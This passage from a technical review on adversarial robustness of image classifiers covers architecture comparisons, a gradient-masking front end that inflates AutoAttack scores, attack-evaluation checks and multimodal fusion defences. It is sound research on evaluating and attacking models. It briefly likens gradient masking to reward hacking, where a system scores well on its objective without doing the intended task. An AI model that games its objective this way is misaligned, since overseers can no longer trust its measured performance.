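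The same list allows a comparison of networks from different teams at a similar size, about 87 million weights each. Mo and colleagues published their models in 2022. Liu and colleagues published theirs in 2023, as did Singh, Croce and Hein, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed in 2024.

| Network (ImageNet, 4/255) | Family | Training | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Transformer | Mo and colleagues | 34.40 |
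| Swin-B | Transformer | Mo and colleagues | 38.30 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 51.56 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | Liu and colleagues | 56.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | Liu and colleagues | 55.82 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | Convolutional | Singh, Croce and Hein | 56.14 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Transformer | Singh, Croce and Hein | 54.66 |

Swin-B's robust accuracy varies by almost 18 points between teams. Within a single team's results, the gap between convolutional networks and transformers is much smaller, at 0.34 points for Liu and colleagues and 1.48 for Singh, Croce and Hein, in opposite directions. An older comparison by Bai and colleagues, cited by Peng and colleagues, found almost no gap, with 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small transformer and 35.51% for a ResNet-50 with GELU. On this evidence, attention neither clearly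 helps nor clearly hurts robustness at these budgets.

The stem seems to matter more, at least for ViT. Reznik and colleagues list accuracy under AutoAttack for 21 robust models on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A ViT-B has 49.7% with the usual 16-by-16 patches and 56.0% with a convolutional stem. For the large ConvNeXt, whose own patches are only 4 by 4, the figures are 60.1% without the convolutional stem and 60.5% with it. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the ViT difference is probably real, while the ConvNeXt difference is well within sampling error. The pattern agrees with the stem experiments in *Robust Principles*, where overlapping patches did better than separate ones. However, different teams trained the networks with and without the new stem, so differences in training recipe could account for part of ViT's six-point gain.

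### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Even careful studies mix the effects of architecture and training data. Peng and colleagues compared their redesigned networks with transformer results taken from the literature. On CIFAR-10, they reported 65.71% robust accuracy for a redesigned WRN-34-12 and 57.58% for the transformer XCiT-L12, but the WRN had also trained on a million generated images. With standard adversarial training alone, the same WRN reached 51.78%, less than the transformer. The ImageNet comparison is fairer. At three matched sizes, the redesigned networks lead XCiT by 1.0 to 2.4 points in robust accuracy, while XCiT has slightly higher clean accuracy at each size.

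The robust accuracy of an unchanged WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 ranges from 48.45% with standard adversarial training in *Robust Principles* to 67.73% with the best recipe in the RobustBench list. This 19-point difference is more than five times the largest gain that Peng and colleagues obtained on CIFAR by changing the architecture.

A matched comparison would give both networks the same training images, including any generated or pretraining data, and the same attack during training. It would also match the computation per image as well as the number of weights, because downsampling later makes some layers process larger feature maps without adding weights. The evaluation would use the same images and attacks for both networks, and training each network several times would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

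Comparing architectures under identical training settings can favour the network for which those settings were first tuned, as the collapse of ConvNeXt under fast training shows. A better rule is to give each architecture the same amount of tuning, but this takes a lot of compute with adversarial training, which is probably the main reason such comparisons are rare. RobustART, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2021, evaluates architectures and training techniques together on variants of ImageNet. Peng and colleagues describe it as the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind.

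### Automated architecture search

A program can search many possible networks for a robust one, instead of researchers testing design rules by hand. RobNet, by Guo and colleagues in 2020, searches over the connections inside a block. AdvRush, by Mok and colleagues in 2021, adds a term to the search that favours networks whose loss changes smoothly with the input.

The gains so far are small. With TRADES training on CIFAR-10, the largest RobNet reaches 47.48% accuracy under AutoAttack and AdvRush reaches 52.08%, both with 33 million weights. Peng and colleagues also used TRADES and measured 51.06% for an ordinary WRN-22-10 with 27 million weights and 51.71% for their redesigned version. RobNet is therefore less robust than a plain wide residual network, and AdvRush is about one point better with somewhat more weights.

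Most architecture searches have used CIFAR-10 because they must evaluate many candidates, and adversarial training multiplies the compute needed for each evaluation several times. The best network found also depends on the dataset, so a result from CIFAR-10 may not carry over to ImageNet. The searches have also concentrated on the wiring of the blocks and left depth, width and activation function to the designer, although these three gave the largest gains in *Robust Principles*. In 2023, Jung and colleagues instead published robustness measurements for every network in one search space, which lets others study the effect of wiring without repeating the training.

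## A front end that passes the standard test but is not robust

The case for the redesigned residual networks depends on AutoAttack, which usually exposes networks that only make their gradients useless to an attacker. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a design that AutoAttack fails to expose. The randomised version keeps about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but about 18% under an attack tailored to the design. Because the design uses only standard, differentiable parts, someone reading it would have little reason to distrust the higher figure.

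### The design and its training

The back end is an ordinary trained classifier, such as a ResNet or a vision transformer. The front end is DnCNN, a convolutional network for removing noise from photographs. It consists of a stack of convolutions with batch normalisation and ReLU, F, and a skip connection that adds the input image x to the stack's output. Like a residual block, it computes f(x) = x + F(x). The whole classifier computes h(f(x)), where h is the back end.

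Boytsov and colleagues freeze the back end's weights and adversarially train only the front end. They use the usual PGD training loop, but with a tiny learning rate, around 0.000001, and for at most one epoch. Adversarial training on CIFAR normally takes dozens of epochs. The resulting front end changes the image so little that clean accuracy stays about the same. The recipe worked in all their tests, which covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and several types of back end.

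None of the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identified is visible here. The front end does no rounding, a single network of this kind has no random parts, and the skip connection gives the gradient a direct path back to the image. Boytsov and colleagues also inspected the gradients during PGD attacks on 500 images. None was infinite or undefined, and only 10 to 30% of the values were close to zero, as in an ordinary network. The only difference was that the most extreme values were ten to a hundred times larger in magnitude with the front end.

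### Why gradient attacks fail

PGD with 50 steps and five restarts reduces an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 0%. With the front end attached, accuracy under the same attack is 88%. Boytsov and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking but do not establish how the front end produces the effect.

The chain rule suggests one possibility. The gradient reaches the image through the front end as

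∇ₓL = (I + J)ᵀ · ∇_zL, with z = f(x)

Here J is the matrix of slopes of the correction F, and I is the identity matrix, which comes from the skip connection. A correction can be tiny and still have steep slopes. For a single pixel value x, the correction F(x) = 0.001 · sin(10,000x) never changes the value by more than 0.001, but its slope ranges from −10 to 10. The slope of f then ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative for almost half of all x, although f rises steadily at any scale that matters to an attacker. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would step the wrong way almost half the time.

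In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) plotted the loss along the gradient direction for other ordinary, differentiable residual networks with masked gradients. The loss rose sharply close to the image and then quickly fell, so the gradient led to a small bump in the loss instead of an adversarial example.

Adversarial training may even encourage this. It lowers the loss on the images PGD finds, which can happen because the network becomes more robust or because PGD becomes worse at finding adversarial examples. A front end that barely alters the image can do little to make a fixed back end more robust, so it would lower the loss mainly by making PGD less effective. Gomes mentions a comparison with reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training objective without doing the intended task.

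The attack that works is a simple variant of BPDA. Since f(x) is close to x, the attacker computes the back end's gradient at x as if the front end were absent, and uses it in PGD against the whole classifier. This needs only ten steps, with five restarts, to reduce the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with its front end to 0%.

Two other results point to gradient masking. Accuracy under gradient attacks stays above zero even at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker set every pixel to any value. Attacks that don't compute the model's gradient also do better than attacks that do. Zero-order PGD, which estimates the gradient by shifting small groups of pixels and measuring the change in the loss, reduces the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with a front end to 5%. On a ResNet-18 with conventional adversarial training and no front end, ordinary PGD is the stronger attack, as is normal. It reduces accuracy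 to 42%, while zero-order PGD reduces it to 53%.

### Why random ensembles also defeat query-based attacks

A single network with the front end fails against the full AutoAttack suite because one of the suite's attacks, Square Attack, needs no gradient. Boytsov and colleagues therefore combined three such networks into an ensemble that picks one at random for each prediction and each gradient computation. Their ResNet-18 results show what each component contributes.

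| Accuracy in % (CIFAR-10, budget 8/255) | One network | One, with front end | Random choice of three | Random choice of three, with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91 | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| PGD | 0 | 88 | 2 | 89 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 1 | 76 | 74 |
| Zero-order PGD | 3 | 5 | 66 | 64 |
| PGD that bypasses the front end | – | 0 | – | 3 |

Square Attack keeps a random change only if the score improves. In the ensemble, consecutive scores come from different networks two-thirds of the time. When they do, the difference between them mostly reflects the switch of network, so the attack keeps useless changes and discards useful ones. Zero-order PGD depends on even smaller differences in the loss and has the same problem.

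Random choice alone does not stop gradient attacks. The three ordinary networks share an architecture, and an adversarial example for one usually works on the others, so PGD succeeds whichever network it uses. Boytsov and colleagues also tried ensembles of three different architectures with adversarial training and no front ends. PGD left these at 64 to 67% accuracy, although their members averaged only 30 to 52% individually. AutoAttack, which averages gradients over the random draws, reduced them to between 29 and 47%, slightly below the members' averages. AutoAttack can therefore handle a random ensemble whose gradients are informative, and through Square Attack it can handle a single network with masked gradients, but it fails against a random ensemble with masked gradients.

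The ImageNet results fit this explanation less well. Square Attack reduces accuracy to 2% both for a single ordinary ResNet-18 and for a random choice among three, while the ensemble with front ends keeps 48%. Three copies of the same downloaded network would produce this pattern, because choosing randomly among identical networks has no effect.

With ordinary back ends, the best ensembles reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet under AutoAttack's averaged gradient attacks followed by Square Attack. All three figures exceed those of the best RobustBench entries, although the leads on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are within sampling error. Under the bypass attack, the ensembles' accuracy was at most 5%.

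### The gap with an adversarially trained back end

The largest gap appeared when Boytsov and colleagues adversarially trained the back end first. For the adaptive attack, they ran AutoAttack's version of PGD on the back end alone, then fed the resulting images to the full classifier. This is a transfer attack whose substitute model is almost identical to the target.

| CIFAR-10, attack budget 8/255 | Training budget | Clean accuracy, % | AutoAttack, gradient attacks only, % | AutoAttack with Square Attack, % | Adaptive attack, % |
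|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 2/255 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| One network | 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 | 43.6 |
| Random choice of three | 2/255 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| Random choice of three | 4/255 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 35.6 |
| Random choice of three | 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

For the ensemble with a training budget of 2/255, accuracy under the two attacks differs by 72.6 points. Boytsov and colleagues tested 500 images and report accuracies of 90.8 ± 2.5% and 18.2 ± 3.6%, which they label 99% confidence intervals. For a sample of this size, the widths are closer to those of 95% intervals, and 99% intervals would be about ±3.3 and ±4.4. The gap is so large that the correction makes no practical difference. The 18.2% is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

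The higher figure alone should have raised suspicion. It is more than 15 points above that of the most robust CIFAR-10 model Bunzel reviewed. The ensemble's accuracy is also only 3.6 points lower on attacked images than on unaltered ones, compared with 18 points lower for that model.

### What RobustBench would have accepted

RobustBench's three entry conditions rule out zero gradients, randomness and optimisation loops. Croce and colleagues explain that defences with these features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they come with a proof. Each feature also causes problems for AutoAttack. Zero gradients disable three of its four attacks, and randomness also interferes with the comparisons that Square Attack relies on. An optimisation loop forces the attacker to compute gradients through every iteration, which takes a lot of computation and is often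 unreliable.

The random ensembles fail RobustBench's condition on randomness, but a single network with the front end meets all three entry conditions. When trained with a budget of 8/255, this network has 60.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would put it around thirtieth on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10, but only 43.6% under the adaptive attack. The entry conditions therefore reduce the risk of a misleading score but do not remove it, which is one reason Croce and colleagues also invite adaptive evaluations from outside.

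People who run AutoAttack on their own models have less protection. When the software detects randomness, it prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues found easy to miss, and recommends a version that contains only gradient attacks. Randomness can also enter by accident. If a programmer leaves a network in training mode, dropout may stay on, which disables random units at every pass and makes the network behave like a random ensemble.

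### Thirteen defences and the k-winners-take-all network

The front end came from researchers investigating the failure of a test, but most overestimates of robustness come from people who believe in their defence and have tried to attack it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. The inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on almost all of them, compared with about a third of new defences in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Using existing techniques, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below what the inventors had claimed. When shown the results, every team of inventors agreed that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

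One of the thirteen was the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer, an idea from models of competition between neurons. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, k is a tenth of the layer's size. A slight change to the image changes which values are kept, and the output jumps. The network's inventors wanted these jumps because they make the gradient useless to an attacker. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the output along a random direction, they found flat stretches separated by sudden steps, all within a perturbation of 0.1%. The gradient gives the slope of the current stretch but no information about the next step.

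The original evaluation used attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts. To attack without the defended network's gradients, it transferred adversarial examples from a separately trained copy, which the front end's inventors considered the strongest option. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally. They note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

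Their own attack smoothed out the jumps by estimating the average slope over a neighbourhood of the image, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image. It reduced the accuracy of the network with ordinary training from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of the adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. An ordinary ResNet-18 keeps over 40% after adversarial training, so the new activation function had removed almost all the benefit of that training. A plausible reason is that the PGD attack used in training could not find good adversarial examples either, so the network never learned to resist them. AutoAttack had measured 18.50% for a network of the same design, which was far below the claim but still a large overestimate.

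### Checks that an architectural claim should pass

These cases suggest several checks, and each one exposes a different error.

The most important check is an adaptive attack on the complete model, with a loss that rises only when the attack comes closer to success. It exposes evaluations that use a standard attack unsuited to the design. In one of the thirteen defences, a separate detector for each class had to approve the classifier's answer. The inventors' attack raised the scores of the detectors for the wrong classes in general, although it only had to fool the detector for the class the classifier had chosen. When Tramèr and colleagues aimed at one class at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

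An evaluator should also keep increasing the number of steps, restarts and random samples until accuracy stops falling, since an attack that stops early makes any model look better. For the detector defence, 200 steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, which is good evidence that the attack had nearly converged. For the defence that masks random pixels, averaging over 40 masks per step cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from 50% to 32%. With a randomised model, it helps to classify the same unaltered image many times. One of the thirteen misclassified such images 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit a picture until the model got it wrong.

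Attacking simplified versions of a defence shows which component its apparent robustness comes from. One defence passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which mathematically returns y but makes the computed gradients unstable. Once this step was removed, attacks broke the defence. Simplification can also reveal real robustness in an unexpected place. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the masking and reconstruction from the pixel-masking defence, they could not push the remaining classifier's accuracy below 10%, so training on masked and reconstructed images had made it slightly robust. Likewise, attacking the back end without the front end shows how robust the complete classifier really is.

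The evaluator should then raise the budget until the attack must succeed, and check that accuracy falls steadily to 0%. In Gomes, a network trained with single-step attacks at a budget of 16/255 had 71% clean accuracy, but 77% under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255. PGD reduced it to 0%. Passing this check is weak evidence against gradient masking. Gomes judged six of 25 networks to have masked gradients, and PGD with an unlimited budget still brought five of those six to 0%.

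Finally, separate code should measure the attack's perturbations. An attack that exceeds the budget understates the model's robustness, while one that uses only part of the budget can overstate it. For one of the thirteen defences, the inventors' own version of PGD omitted the sign function, so its step size depended on the size of the gradient, which can vary by several orders of magnitude. AutoAttack reports the largest change it made and whether all pixel values are valid. In an example that Croce and colleagues publish, the largest change is 0.03137, or 8/255.

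### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks look for symptoms, and a weak attack may show none. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose testing the attack itself on a network that certainly has an adversarial example. They compare this to a unit test in software, which runs a piece of code on a case with a known answer. For most of the CIFAR-10 defences they examined, the procedure was as follows:

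1. Take a test image and draw 999 random points around it, all within the perturbation budget. Draw one more point at a corner of the permitted region, where every pixel value has changed by the full budget.
2. Pass all these points and the original image through every layer of the defended network except the last, without changing those layers.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original image and the 999 points in one class and the corner point in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
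4. Run the original evaluation's attack on this modified network, with the same settings, and record whether it finds any point within the budget that belongs to the other class.
5. Repeat this for 512 images. The share of successes is the attack's score, and 0.95 is the pass mark.

Step 3 guarantees that the corner point is an adversarial example, so the network's robustness can't explain a failed attack. The test keeps nearly the whole defence in place, including any component that masks gradients. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer's outputs to the range of the old ones, because some attacks fail on very large or very small scores.

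The test's difficulty needs adjusting because almost any attack will succeed if the new layer assigns a large region to the other class. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore place the boundary very close to the corner point and also run a purely random search as a control. A high score is not evidence that an attack works if random search does at least as well. They recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds nearly every time. If the attack doesn't reach that success rate on any version, it fails the test.

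Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen defences, six of which Tramèr and colleagues had also studied. Eleven of the evaluations failed, including one of a 2021 training method by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had yet broken. The attack in that evaluation found the planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let the batch normalisation statistics change during the attack. Once Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example for 100% of images, and the method's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

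Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, since random search already succeeded more than 75% of the time. For four defences, an improved attack broke the defence but still failed the test, probably because a stronger attack exists. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation, and an evaluation that fails may overstate robustness.

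For models with a detector, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice. The planted example must escape detection in one run and trigger the detector in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one run but should fail the other. Classifiers without a linear last layer need their own version of the test. Others have since adopted the method. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that the original attack on a multi-resolution defence passed the test 60% of the time.

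### Automating adaptive attacks

All of this takes skilled labour, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) has since tested whether AI agents that write and run code can break published defences without help. Agents built for other benchmarks broke none. The strongest agent built for this task worked through four sub-tasks modelled on how a person would proceed. It broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises (75%) but only 9 of 51 in researchers' own code (17%).

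Talluri gives slightly different figures for the same benchmark. The agent that scored 75% on the exercises scored 13% on real code, and a stronger language model scored 21%. Either way, agents could already break some real defences without human help in early 2025. Language models have improved a lot since then, so these numbers probably understate what agents can do now. An agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence works.

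To save compute, Talluri's own AUTO-ART framework screens models before running more demanding attacks. It scores robustness by how well a network's features separate the classes, which is about 30 times faster to compute, and checks whether gradient attacks have converged. The convergence check draws on a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that even TRADES can mask gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights.

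Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged by the screening did have masked gradients. This figure does not measure how many masked models the screening missed, and it comes from the tool's sole developer. Talluri also reports that the fast score ranks models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack. But AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of designs like the random ensemble with front ends, so a score that agreed with it would overestimate their robustness too.

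## A two-stream network that combines object and scene features

In *Contextual Fusion For Adversarial Robustness*, Akumalla, Haney and Bazhenov (2020) combined a network that recognises objects with one that recognises scenes. They reported better resistance to attack with no loss of clean accuracy. However, their gradient attack targeted only the object network, and testing a model by attacking only one part of it can greatly overstate its robustness.

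### The argument from association cortex

Mammalian brains process sight, hearing and the other senses in specialised regions, and the association cortex links the results into one representation of an object. Akumalla and colleagues argue that this makes recognition more stable, because one sense can compensate when another is noisy or lacks information. Drivers, for example, watch and listen to traffic, and insects navigate by sight and smell. An ordinary image classifier has only one stream of information, so it cannot compensate in this way.

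The analogy is imperfect because eyes and ears are separate sensors, while the two networks receive the same pixels. An attacker who alters the image alters the input to both, so any protection has to come from the networks responding differently to the same change.

### How the two streams combine

Both streams are ResNet-18 networks. One has learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, and the other has learned to recognise 365 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and abbeys, from a dataset called Places365. Each turns a picture into 512 features. The joint classifier places the two lists end to end and feeds the 1,024 numbers into a single trained layer, which computes the score of each class c as

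s_c(x) = w_c · φ_object(x) + v_c · φ_scene(x) + constant

Here φ_object and φ_scene are the two feature lists, and w_c and v_c are the trained weights. The score is the sum of an object part and a scene part.

Akumalla and colleagues tested the design on two datasets. The first was a subset of MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with a box drawn around each object. They kept pictures that had at most two instances of a single kind of object and whose boxed area covered no more than half the picture. This left 7,500 images in 24 classes, with a quarter of the images used for testing. The second was CIFAR-10, with its images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. For COCO, they trained only the final layers. For CIFAR-10, they also retrained the whole object network but kept the scene network's features fixed so that it would still represent scenes.

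### Blurring the object

In the first test, Akumalla and colleagues blurred the area inside the object's box and left the surroundings sharp. The object network's features for the blurred pictures all shifted together, away from its features for the sharp pictures, while the scene network's features stayed in their usual range.

The joint classifier was more accurate than the object network at almost every strength of blur. The gain was larger when the surroundings were more informative. With eight classes from different broad categories, such as dogs, aeroplanes and toilets, the gain was about 10 points at a moderate blur (a standard deviation of 10). With eight classes from the same broad category, such as dogs, horses and sheep, it was about 5 points.

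This is good evidence that context helps when the object itself is hard to see, but it isn't evidence of adversarial robustness, because the blur doesn't depend on the model and leaves the scene network's best information intact. Relying on context could also hurt when an object appears in unusual surroundings.

### The attack on the object network

For the second test, Akumalla and colleagues used FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. They computed the altered pictures on the object network and tested all three classifiers on them. On COCO, the object network's accuracy soon fell to chance as the perturbation budget grew. The scene network's accuracy fell much more slowly, and the joint classifier's was in between. On unaltered pictures, the joint classifier matched the object network.

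On CIFAR-10, the joint classifier did only slightly better than the object network. CIFAR-10 pictures show little beyond the object, so the scene network reached about 60% clean accuracy, compared with 85% for the object network. The trained layer therefore relied mostly on object features, whereas on COCO it had weighted the two streams almost equally.

This suggested forcing the classifier to rely more on the scene. Akumalla and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

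loss = cross-entropy + α · ‖θ_object‖²

θ_object contains the final layer's weights on the object features, and a larger α pushes them closer to zero. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 10. With α = 10, the joint classifier was nearly as accurate under attack as the scene network alone, and it kept high clean accuracy. It also outperformed adversarial training at every attack strength they tested.

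That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the adversarial training used a budget of 0.3, and training at such a large budget can greatly reduce accuracy. On pixel values between 0 and 1, 0.3 is more than nine times the usual 8/255. If the budget instead applied after normalisation, which stretches the values four- or fivefold, it was still about twice the usual one. More importantly, the penalty moves weight away from the stream under attack, so the designer must know which stream the attacker will choose.

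### Attacking the sum

Against the joint classifier, the FGSM images amount to a transfer attack whose substitute model is one of the target's two streams. A white-box attacker would instead use the gradient of the joint score, which is no harder to compute because the whole model is differentiable.

Suppose, for example, that a picture has four input values. Let f and b be the margins of the object and scene streams, where a margin is the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score. The joint classifier is correct when f + b is positive. On the unaltered picture, f = b = 1. Both streams are linear, with gradients (2, −1, 1, 0) for f and (0, 1, 1, 2) for b, and the attacker may change each input value by up to 0.4.

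| Attack | Change to the inputs | f | b | f + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| On f alone | (−0.4, +0.4, −0.4, 0) | −0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| On f + b | (−0.4, 0, −0.4, −0.4) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The attack on f alone reduces f by 0.4 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 1.6. It leaves b unchanged, because raising the second input increases b by as much as lowering the third decreases it. The joint classifier is still correct, with a margin of 0.4. The gradient of the sum is (2, 0, 2, 2), so the attack on the sum reduces the joint margin by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and the classifier fails. This attack reduces f by less than the first one, but it also makes b negative.

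Fusion helps a little in this example. The object stream alone fails once the budget exceeds 0.25, while the joint classifier fails above 0.33, because changing the second input affects the two streams in opposite directions. But attacking f alone puts the joint classifier's limit at 0.5, which makes the gain look three times as large as it is.

The penalty on object weights can widen this gap. If the joint classifier counts f at a quarter of its value, an attack on f alone needs a budget of 1.25 to succeed. The gradient of the new joint score is (0.5, 0.75, 1.25, 2), so a direct attack succeeds once the budget exceeds 0.28, down from 0.33. The classifier has therefore become less robust, even though the original test shows an improvement.

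Real networks are not linear, so we can't use the example to predict how far the joint classifier's accuracy would fall. However, both streams had standard training on ImageNet or Places365, and white-box attacks reduce the accuracy of networks trained this way to about 0%. There is little reason to expect the sum of two such networks to do much better.

In *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks*, Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2023) apply similar reasoning to another design based on the brain, modelled on the division of labour between its hemispheres. One part of the system recognises components of an object, such as a bird's beak or wing, and the other recognises the whole. They argue that an attacker must defeat both parts, but in the example above a single perturbation turned both margins negative.

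Siddique and colleagues report that their system was more accurate than deep networks by 19.05 to 41.02% on clean images of 200 bird species, and by 1.36 to 49.22% on adversarial images made with FGSM and an iterative attack. If both ranges cover the same networks, at least one of those networks lost less accuracy under attack than the new system did. Some of the system's lead on adversarial images may therefore reflect its higher accuracy on clean ones.

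### When the attacker can reach only one stream

Separate streams are more likely to help when they come from separate sensors and the attacker can alter only one. Self-driving cars, for example, often combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the example above, an attacker who could reduce f but not change b would need a budget of 0.5, twice what it takes to defeat the object stream alone. The protection is still limited, because a large enough error in f can outweigh b.

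In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that this happens easily in practice. They attacked one of three input sources with ten steps of PGD and left the other two clean. One task was to name the action in EPIC-Kitchens videos from frames, motion and sound. Another was to find cars and other road users in the KITTI driving dataset from a camera picture and two depth maps. KITTI scores are average precision, which penalises both missed objects and false detections.

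| Way of combining three sources | Kitchen actions, clean, % | Video frames attacked, % | KITTI cars, clean | Camera picture attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the features | 30.2 | 0.0 | 93.5 | 14.3 |
| Averaging the outputs | 27.6 | 0.0 | 93.6 | 12.6 |
| Trained gates on each source | 30.6 | 6.2 | 89.4 | 57.2 |
| Odd-one-out network | 31.4 | 16.8 | 90.6 | 85.1 |
| The two clean sources only | – | 21.9 | – | 90.4 |

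Akumalla and colleagues joined the features, but this method fails almost completely even though two of the three sources are correct. Averaging does no better. Attacks computed on a single-source network also transferred to the fused model, so an attacker doesn't need to know how the model combines its sources or what the other sources contain.

Yang and colleagues propose an odd-one-out network as the remedy. It compares the features from the three sources and estimates the probability that each source is the altered one, plus the probability that none is. The model has four fusion layers, one for each probability. Three of them each ignore a different source, and the fourth uses all three. The model then averages their outputs, weighted by the four probabilities. Training generates attacks against the complete model but updates only the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers, which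 hold about 3.3% of the weights on KITTI.

Yang and colleagues attacked this model with full knowledge of the defence, which makes their result much stronger evidence than an attack on one stream of a fused classifier. But their attack ran for only ten steps, which is a light test for a model whose gates could mask its gradients. The method also needs redundancy between its sources. The network identified the attacked source in at least 93.5% of cases on KITTI, where the sources overlap heavily, but in only 73.4 to 88.6% on the kitchen videos.

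Two streams would not be enough for this kind of comparison, because if an object network and a scene network disagree, there is no way to tell from that alone which one is wrong. Even three streams are not always independent. The motion data in EPIC-Kitchens and one of the KITTI depth maps come from camera images, so a change in front of the camera could affect two of the three sources.

Results for cameras combined with LiDAR are more mixed. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that detectors using both sensors were usually more robust to attacks on one sensor than single-sensor detectors. Early fusion, which joins the camera and LiDAR data at the input, was more robust than late fusion, which joins the features of two separate networks. The advantage was large only when the attacker could alter the whole camera image, and it mostly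 disappeared after adversarial training.

Differences in attack strength may reconcile this with the near-total failures that Yang and colleagues reported. In the linear example, a second stream that the attacker can't reach doubles the budget an attack needs, but gives no protection once the attacker exceeds that budget. Wang and colleagues likewise found that all their models did very badly under the strongest attacks on the whole image.

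Other work supports the more pessimistic view. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) found that standard training doesn't guarantee robustness even to noise on one source. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021) found that a second input gave one fusion model only limited protection. In *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), Cheng, Choi and colleagues compromised all six camera-LiDAR detectors they tested by attacking the camera alone, although LiDAR contributes more to detection. They argue that a fusion model is no more robust than its most vulnerable input.

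Adversarial training doesn't easily remove the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained models against attacks on one sensor, the models often became less robust to attacks on the other, and sometimes to attacks on the same sensor. Training the early-fusion model against attacks on the whole camera picture reduced its score on clean inputs from 0.361 to 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training against attacks on both sensors avoided many of these side effects but improved robustness only slightly. Wang and colleagues used fast adversarial training, so the standard method might do better.

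Later methods try to balance robustness across the inputs. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that attacks are stronger when they concentrate on the more vulnerable inputs. Its training method therefore penalises the size of the gradient for every input, so that none remains especially vulnerable. Certified defences come with a proof of robustness instead of relying on tests, and the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists MMCert as the first for models with several kinds of input.

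### Ensembles trained to be different

When all the streams receive the same picture, the remaining option is to make the networks respond to it differently. Training them separately is not enough, because adversarial examples still transfer between them. Several training methods therefore try to drive the members of an ensemble apart:

- ADP, by Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, encourages the members to disagree about the classes other than the top one.
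- GAL, by Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalises the members for having loss gradients that point in similar directions.
- TRS also pushes the gradients apart, and makes each member's loss smoother.
- DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples made against the others.

*Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2023) reprints results for three of these methods on CIFAR-10. The white-box attacks have a budget of only 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 allowed for the transfer attacks.

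| Accuracy in % | Separate training | ADP | GAL | DVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack, 3 members | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.7 | 53.2 |
| Transfer attack, 8 members | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 63.6 |
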